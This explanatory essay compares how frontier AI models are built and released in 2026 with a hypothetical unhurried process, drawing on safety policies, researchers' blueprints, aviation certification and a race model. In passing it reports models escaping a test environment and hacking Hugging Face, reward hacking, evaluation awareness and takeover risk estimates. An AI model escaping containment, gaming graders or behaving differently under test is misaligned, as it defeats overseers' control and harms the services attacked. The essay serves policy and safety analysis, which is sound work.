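# What an unhurried AI development process would look like, and how far current practice falls short

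## How frontier AI models are built and released today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best documented are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They compete with xAI and Meta in the United States and with Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Leaders of several of these companies have warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and the same companies are working hard to stay ahead of one another.

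That raises the suspicion of race pressure, the incentive to cut or skip precautions because a rival may otherwise get ahead. This is hard to check because nobody can observe how OpenAI would work if Anthropic didn't exist. Instead, we can work out how a competent developer would proceed if being overtaken did it no harm (an unhurried process) and compare that with documented practice. A gap between the two at any stage of development may or may not come from the race. The comparison first requires a description of ordinary development.

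### From raw text to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published a good deal about the weeks before, which makes it a convenient case to examine.

Development starts with pretraining. The developer gathers and filters a very large amount of text and other data, and a neural network learns to predict each next fragment of text from what comes before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Over trillions of fragments, the model gains broad knowledge and skill with language and code, but it is not yet reliably helpful or safe. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Developers disclose little about their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers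 data and training in a few short paragraphs, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 lists only broad kinds of source: public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Current models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they learn to try different strategies and catch their own mistakes largely during this stage. This stage also introduces new hazards. Many tasks give the model tools, so it runs code on real machines before its training is finished. And if the grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

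Safety training takes place throughout the other two steps, though it is often described as a third. OpenAI reports safety changes to Astra's training that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to produce malicious instructions that the model then learned to resist. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

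The developer's own staff usually start using a model before customers get it. This internal deployment matters more than it once did because staff use the model to write the company's code. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that could block internal use altogether. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before letting staff adopt it widely as a coding agent. A condition that must be met before training, internal use or release can continue, such as passing this evaluation, is called a gate.

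An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers. Others check whether the model stays within its instructions, or whether a determined user can get round its safeguards. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and considers the trend as well as the final version. Developers run most of these tests themselves and bring in outsiders for some. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside test of Astra's successor. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access on 26 October, sent first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

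The test was short, but it led OpenAI to change the model. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Tests like these have a known weakness. A model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can change its behaviour.

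Developers release a model with a system card, a document that reports their tests and safeguards for that model. System cards have grown long, and the one for Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which assesses the risk from all its models and safeguards together.

Developers sometimes limit who can use a model at release. Constellation Research reported that OpenAI gave Astra to selected customers first. Anthropic releases a single underlying model in two versions, Fable for everyone, with filters on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos for vetted organisations, without those filters. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had put the filters' robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and left their precision for later. As a result, the filters blocked more harmless requests, so this example is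 weak evidence about whether faster releases are less safe.

Work on a model also continues after release. OpenAI amended Astra's system card on three dates in its first month. On 9 September it added that a lack of observed failures does not mean the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and a week later it added a section about always-on agents built on the same model.

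### Where a developer can stop, and who decides

A developer can interrupt a training run at almost any point and resume from the latest checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. A pause delays training and leaves hardware idle, but it does not destroy the model.

OpenAI paused some of its AI training in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but many other workloads stayed paused until they met new security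 rules.

Staff well below the chief executive have some of the authority to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, OpenAI had set out its safeguards stage by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that statement, reports that a stop order halts a research model's output within 35 seconds.

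Release decisions are made at a higher level and are based on voluntary safety policies, in which a developer names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards it will put in place at each. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third major version. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's latest risk assessment. Since April 2026, a separate body, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been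 able to request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but this power does not extend to release decisions. Anthropic (2026) states on its policy page that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

All these people work for the company or were appointed under rules that it wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's policy has had eight versions in under three years. Even a fixed text leaves room for judgement, as Astra shows. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of models at the highest level of cyber capability, called Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be at that level, then tightened security and paused part of the work on it. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was at that level, and released it two days later.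 Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on what counts as having specified the safeguards, which OpenAI itself decided.

Governments can also order a stop. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry on the system card. The government acted under export law rather than any rule about testing AI.

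### What the law requires

Developers' legal duties are mostly to assess, publish and report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Every provider must document its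 models and publish a summary of the training data; OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. Providers of the largest models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft, and can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither law requires a regulator's approval before a developer trains or releases a model. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework for these obligations and says some of its internal practices go beyond them.

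### The pace in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each replaced their strongest public model within eleven weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors 69 days later, on 9 November.

OpenAI took 75 days to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) documented on 17 November. In between, it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September, published an update to both, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October, and covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October. The longest gap between these documents was 22 days. Less than a year earlier, on 11 December 2025, the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* had covered what was then the company's new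 model, GPT-5.2. Even so, Constellation Research said at Astra's launch that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

The interval between releases does not measure how long a developer spent on a model, because work on several models overlaps and one round of pretraining can feed more than one release. OpenAI said in April 2025 that releases were coming faster because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. It concluded that testing must fit the faster pace, with automated evaluations for each release and slower, deeper studies from time to time. Short intervals alone therefore do not prove that a developer skipped a precaution.

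Not all of the steps are trivial, though. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the point at which a model helps every researcher in the company as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that finding from the system card and credits OpenAI for admitting it, but doubts that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

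### The unhurried developer

The developer in the comparison has today's knowledge, staff and money, and it still wants to build powerful AI. It differs from real developers only in that it loses nothing if another company overtakes it.

The conditions keep the comparison from being too easy. Holding knowledge fixed means that a real company isn't faulted for failing to run a test that does not exist yet, although an unhurried developer might choose to wait while researchers invent it. Holding money fixed means that an expensive precaution still has to compete with other uses of the same hardware and people, so ordinary thrift is not mistaken for race pressure. The last condition is artificial, because a real company that falls behind loses customers, and with them the income that pays for its safety staff. Some developers would add that the world also loses if a less careful company takes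 the lead. The comparison sets these losses aside to show how they affect current practice, and it leaves open whether anyone should work this way in the world as it is.

An unhurried process also differs from a permanent halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators the chance to confirm it. Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on the pace, whereas the unhurried developer has no rival to worry about, but the same reasoning applies. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and Amodei calls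 them a "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong.

If that is right, a developer that stopped training permanently would lose much of the evidence it needs. An unhurried developer would keep training but pause often, each time setting a condition for resuming. OpenAI did roughly this in August when it put its largest run on hold. The run was to wait until smaller ones had tested the safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment.

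## The whole process if nobody were in a hurry

Several researchers and one chief executive have described how the development of very powerful AI ought to go from start to finish. They all assume the developer has at least one competitor, and some of their advice is about staying ahead of that competitor or getting it to slow down too. The rest is a reasonable first sketch of an unhurried process.

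### The blueprints

The oldest blueprint is also the strictest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it in 2017 as a test for projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. MIRI's staff tried for years to produce a revised version they were happy with, failed, and published the draft almost unedited. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, judges a project on these points:

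- Trustworthy command: the people who can give orders, including the order to stop, deserve to be trusted with the technology.
- Research closure: the project can keep a dangerous finding to itself instead of publishing it.
- Strong operational security: outsiders, including governments, cannot easily steal the code or the model.
- Commitment to the common good: the project works for humanity at large and not just for its owners or its country.
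- Alignment mindset: staff put a large share of their effort into alignment and keep looking for ways in which their own safety arguments could be wrong.
- Requisite resources: the project has enough money, computing power and talent to be among the first to build AGI.

MIRI's strategy summary from the same year, which a colleague quotes beneath Yudkowsky's post, adds two more demands. The project needs a big enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers must be able to explain what each part of the system is computing and why the parts work safely together. MIRI believed no project met all the conditions at the time. An unhurried developer wouldn't need the lead and could relax the demand for resources, since it doesn't have to finish first. It would still need the security, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

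Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, starts instead from how much delay politics might allow. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out four plans and adds a Plan E for a world in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Lead time | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
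| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company, out of its own lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team in a company that is mostly not interested | Almost none | Getting safety research out of the models with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that is at least plausibly safe |

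A handoff means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his figure for Plan D as about 45% and treats that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. These are one researcher's tentative estimates, and the drop from 45% to 7% is largely a guess about how much ten years would reduce the risk.

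The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since worked out its own Plan A in great detail. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that companies would keep training models under a shared capability ceiling, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds, and set those models to work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

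The decade in this plan is roughly an estimate of how long the treaty would hold, and of how long a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips would need to build something dangerous with them. It is not an estimate of how long alignment takes. Greenblatt's lead times also measure the available delay, not how long the work would take.

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, comes closer to describing the work in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account of what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to do. It has three chapters, divided by how capable the best models are. The first covers preparation. The second begins when models could replace people in any remote job, including AI research. The developer then gets them to do much of the remaining safety work. In the third, the models are broadly superhuman. Bowman lists no tasks for this chapter because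 by then the developer either has solved the core safety problems or is unlikely to recover from a major error.

Most of the checklist would suit an unhurried developer. The company keeps a few draft safety cases and chooses research to fill the gaps in them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company builds tests for each level of danger while its systems are still one level below it. A separate team looks for flaws in the safety case, and the board decides whether to accept it, ideally by deferring to trusted outside bodies. The company also prepares to pause without knowing when it could resume.

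Bowman adds a test for the policy itself, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting such risks. If the policy is well written, another developer that adopts it and puts a sceptic in charge of it will still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see it.

One item on the list does depend on rivals. Bowman writes that "staying close to the frontier is perhaps our top priority" during the preparation chapter, subject to strict safety constraints, because a company without frontier models can't do the safety work. That argument is sensible for a company in a race, but an unhurried developer wouldn't need this item and would face much less danger of being ruined by a long pause.

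Dario Amodei runs the same company and by the autumn of 2026 wanted a slower pace. Two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His September essay proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

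1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying that each side complies.

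*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI doesn't build its successors without people, and would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei adds that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both points with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

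Amodei's essays are mostly about who should make developers go slowly, and less about what developers should do with the time. Anthropic has given one example of how to use it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that Anthropic had a lot of work to do before it was ready to train.

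### How an airliner gets approved

Other industries already put their products through a long series of checkpoints. In the United States, the manufacturer of a new airliner first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the certification basis, the list of safety requirements the design must meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The equivalent for AI would be a written specification of what a model must do and must never do.

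The two sides then agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each requirement, whether by calculation, ground test or flight. An AI developer could do the same by drafting its safety case before training.

The airframe then goes through ground tests, where it must hold for three seconds without failing under one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. An AI developer does something similar when it attacks its own safeguards harder than it expects any user to.

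Early test flights stay well inside the aircraft's limits. Pilots go faster and higher only after engineers have studied the results so far. The same reasoning supports raising AI capability in small steps. FAA pilots later fly the aircraft, and the FAA issues the type certificate. The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years. It can still ground an aircraft after approving it, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes.

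An AI developer that tried to copy this would get stuck at the beginning, because there is no agreed specification of a safe general AI. An airliner has one job, and engineers can list most of the ways it might fail and estimate how likely each one is. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must have an expected rate below about one in a billion flight hours, which engineers can calculate from the failure rates of the parts.

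A general-purpose model, by contrast, receives whatever task a user types. It has no parts with known failure rates, and people disagree about which of its answers would be harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specifying a system's purpose and verifying that the system meets the specification as research topics, whereas both are routine requirements in aviation.

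In *The Checklist*, Bowman writes that Anthropic does not expect to be able to specify in advance which tests the more dangerous models would have to pass, so it commits to making a safety case instead. This is a reasonable substitute, but the result then depends heavily on who judges the safety case.

AI development differs from aviation in other ways too. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better as a result, which a wing can't do. Engineers can use well-understood physics to calculate the loads on a larger wing, but no comparable theory predicts a new model's abilities from those of the last one. AI developers can also use a half-tested model to help design its successor, which nobody does with aircraft. And after a crash, investigators can find the cause and manufacturers can correct the design, whereas the worst AI accidents might leave nobody able to do so. AI developers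 can therefore learn from aviation what order to work in and how long careful work takes, but following the same process wouldn't give them the same confidence in the result.

### Six stages and a rough calendar

The blueprints and the aviation example can be combined into one sequence for a single new frontier model.

| Stage | What goes in | What the developer checks | What stops the work | Months |
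|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the step | Results from the last model, a forecast of the new one's abilities, a draft safety case | Whether security and safeguards would hold if the model turned out stronger than forecast | Weak security, or a hole in the safety case that nobody knows how to fill | 2 |
| 2. Train under supervision | The approved plan and isolated computers | Alignment and dangerous abilities at several checkpoints | Signs of misalignment, an escape from the test environment, or abilities well above the forecast | 4 |
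| 3. Test | The trained model, with and without its safeguards | Dangerous abilities, behaviour, resistance to misuse, and the reliability of the tests | A dangerous ability without a matching safeguard, or results that evaluation awareness may have distorted | 3 |
| 4. Look inside | The model's weights and the odd results from testing | Whether its internal computations fit the explanation of its behaviour in the safety case | Evidence of hidden aims, or important behaviour that nobody can explain | 2 |
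| 5. Outside review | The full safety case, internal records and access to the model | Whether independent experts can reproduce the main results or break the argument | A serious objection without an answer | 3 |
| 6. Decide and widen use | The reviewed safety case | How the model behaves with the company's staff, then selected customers, then everyone | A serious incident, or safeguards that work worse than they did in tests | 4 |

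Stopping during the training stage need not end a project. Under a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the developer audits the model at several points. If there are signs of misalignment, it looks quickly for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes its plans and explains as well as it can why the problem looks intractable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This team is separate from the people who manage the risks, because people who have spent months building a safeguard are badly placed to judge how likely it is to fail.

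The developer inspects the model's internals in a separate stage to get at least one source of evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves, since evaluation awareness can undermine any test of behaviour. In the final stage, the developer treats its own staff as the first customers. Until then, staff use the model only to study it, and it does no work on its successor. Current practice is looser. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-6 Astra widely within the company before releasing it.

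The durations are illustrative and do not come from any of the blueprints. Two months of planning is slightly more than the six weeks Anthropic added before its next pretraining run. Four months of training leaves room for at least one rewind. Three months of testing gives evaluators time to build new tests if the model recognizes the old ones as tests. Three months of outside review allows several rounds in which reviewers find a problem, receive a corrected model and test it again. SecureBio completed one such round in 18 days, but it covered only biological risks.

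Together the six stages take 18 months, compared with recent release intervals of 69 days at Anthropic and 75 at OpenAI. Those companies work on several models at once, and an unhurried developer could also partly overlap its work. Planning a model requires the results from the previous one, including the outside review, so it could start 14 months into the previous model's process, while that model was still being rolled out to more users. A new frontier model would then come out every 14 months, about six times the current interval.

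If these durations seem padded, halving them all would still leave an interval about three times as long as today's. A developer that ran all six stages one after another in 75 days, in the same proportions, would have 12 or 13 days for testing and the same for outside review.

A smaller or lightly modified version of a model that had already passed could go through a shorter sequence. GPT-6.2 Astra probably could not, because it crossed OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is the kind of change the stages are meant to examine.

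### Whether months could be enough

On this calendar, eight frontier models in succession would fit in Plan A's ten years, at most two in Plan B's one to three years, and none in Plan C's two to nine months.

Supporters of Plan C would use the months differently. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses a set of rough research notes on what a responsible leading company should do with a lead of 1 to 12 months. Under that plan, the company keeps scaling until its models can automate both AI research and continuing safety work, then stops and uses most of its lead. More capable models speed up safety research, so a month of delay late in the process yields more than a month early on. Researchers can also study something closer to the systems they are worried about. But the company accepts some risk of losing control while scaling to that point.

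This advice is for people who are short of time, according to the notes themselves. A project with a large lead could also pause earlier and still have enough time for the later pause. An unhurried developer doesn't have to ration a lead, so the plan conflicts with the six stages much less than it first seems to.

The notes also give little reason to think that months would be enough. They say that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". That seems inconsistent with Greenblatt's earlier figure of 45% for Plan D, in which the company has even less time and will. Either the outlook had worsened by 2026 or the percentages were never very firm, and probably both are true.

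Amodei is more hopeful. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. But the measure he has described most concretely, a waiting period before each new model may help with AI research, would add less time than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found a delay of about four months. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. For the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted, they found a delay of 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude before the point of no return and multiplies by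 14, which gives 84 days. The waiting period is only one part of Amodei's framework, and he would let an agency lengthen it, so the full framework might add more time.

Mowshowitz's objection is more basic. He thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a developer could complete every stage on schedule and still have a dangerous model, because the checks would be too weak.

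Yudkowsky thinks even less in terms of months. In its 2017 summary, MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe afterwards without "long, multi-year delays", so it wanted developers to choose an approach they could understand from the start. In a later discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that cooperation among a few projects, or even several governments, would not save anyone, because somebody else would build AGI 3 months or 2 years later. An unhurried developer would not have that worry but would still face the technical problem. Nobody can explain today's models part by part in the way MIRI asked for, so by its standard they would all fail the fourth stage, however many months were added to the table.

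Much of the disagreement is about what the checks would find. OpenAI corrected the fault that SecureBio found within about a week, and Anthropic worked through its 18,000 security issues within weeks. If most faults are like these, 18 months is generous. But nobody knows how long it would take to repair a model with hidden aims that survive retraining, and the 18-month schedule covers only problems that developers already know how to fix.

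## How rivalry changes safety decisions, and how to recognise its effects

A developer that releases a new frontier model after 75 days instead of 14 months may fear that a rival will overtake it, doubt that the extra months would reveal anything, or want the income sooner. Knowing what fear of a rival does on its own helps to tell these motives apart. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model in which only this fear can make a team careless.

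### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

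Suppose there are two teams with the same enmity, and both know who is ahead and by how much. Call the lead Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

- If it overtakes, it wins with safety just under *s* − Δ, so that is roughly the value it can expect.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

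The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still finishing first, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

In words, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This matches the result in the paper. Here it is for a lead of 0.2, which is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution:

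| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower could overtake with safety just under 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. The leader has the same skill and lead in every row. The risk rises from zero to 80% only because the teams care more about losing.

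More teams usually make the race more dangerous and, less obviously, so does more information about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both. With five teams, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities might be giving up safety in a race it would have won anyway. Today's developers publish test scores with every release, so they are closer to the better-informed teams. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that keeping capabilities secret would make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

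### What the model leaves out

The paper mentions some of its simplifications. It assumes that teams know capabilities exactly or not at all, settle at once on a final level of safety, and all have the same level of enmity toward each other.

That last assumption matters a good deal. If the lead stays at 0.2 but the leader is an unhurried developer with an enmity of 0, while the follower's enmity stays at 1, the leader chooses total safety. The follower can then win with safety just under 0.8, and it has no reason to go lower, because a disaster would be worth nothing to it. The chance of disaster is about 20% instead of 80%, even though the careful team loses.

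A bigger omission is the difficulty of making AI safe. No real developer knows how to make its AI completely safe, but every team in the model does and only has to decide how much of that safety to give up. The model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster, and only at the end of the race, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. Finally, the model has only one race. Real developers release AI models every few months and can respond to one another's conduct in the next round, which gives them chances to cooperate that the model's teams lack.

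Precautions can also help a company compete. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. If he is right, the model overstates how much at least some precautions hurt a company's ability to compete. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it has a serious drawback, because Anthropic also draws the other companies into a race to superintelligence.

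### What Anthropic promises on its own

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out fairly exactly which of the company's promises depend on its rivals. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, includes a table of dangerous abilities. For each ability, one column summarises what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic believes these recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low if everyone followed them, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

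One row covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a new chemical or biological weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. Acting alone, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones, such as filters and access controls, to more kinds of request. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. The industry-wide recommendation is much more demanding. Each developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by states.

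Another row is about automated research, meaning models that could replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Here Anthropic's own plan includes:

- ambitious and possibly unconventional research on security;
- logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for signs of trouble;
- alignment assessments that make real use of interpretability;
- an internal team that is better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

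The recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that no user could cause a catastrophe with their models, even with a powerful state's backing, and that no insider could either, including the chief executive. Developers should also show that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training, or that the models are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

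Anthropic's own column mostly lists work to do, while the recommendations are about results. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its bug bounty goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system tested on its biological weapons filters. That is a real achievement, but outperforming a few hundred bounty hunters doesn't establish that an attack by a state would fail.

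The table has two more rows, on known types of chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage by misaligned models. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in both but does not guarantee it. The two columns differ mainly where a developer would have to defend against very capable attackers.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

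If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if it has to.

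If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first of these commitments is close to the race model's formula, since Anthropic's caution lasts as long as its lead. But none of the three requires a delay in the situation the race model warns about most, when a rival is just behind and Anthropic either can't tell whether its safeguards work or knows that they don't. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but admits that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so it is hard to argue that either company has a clear lead.

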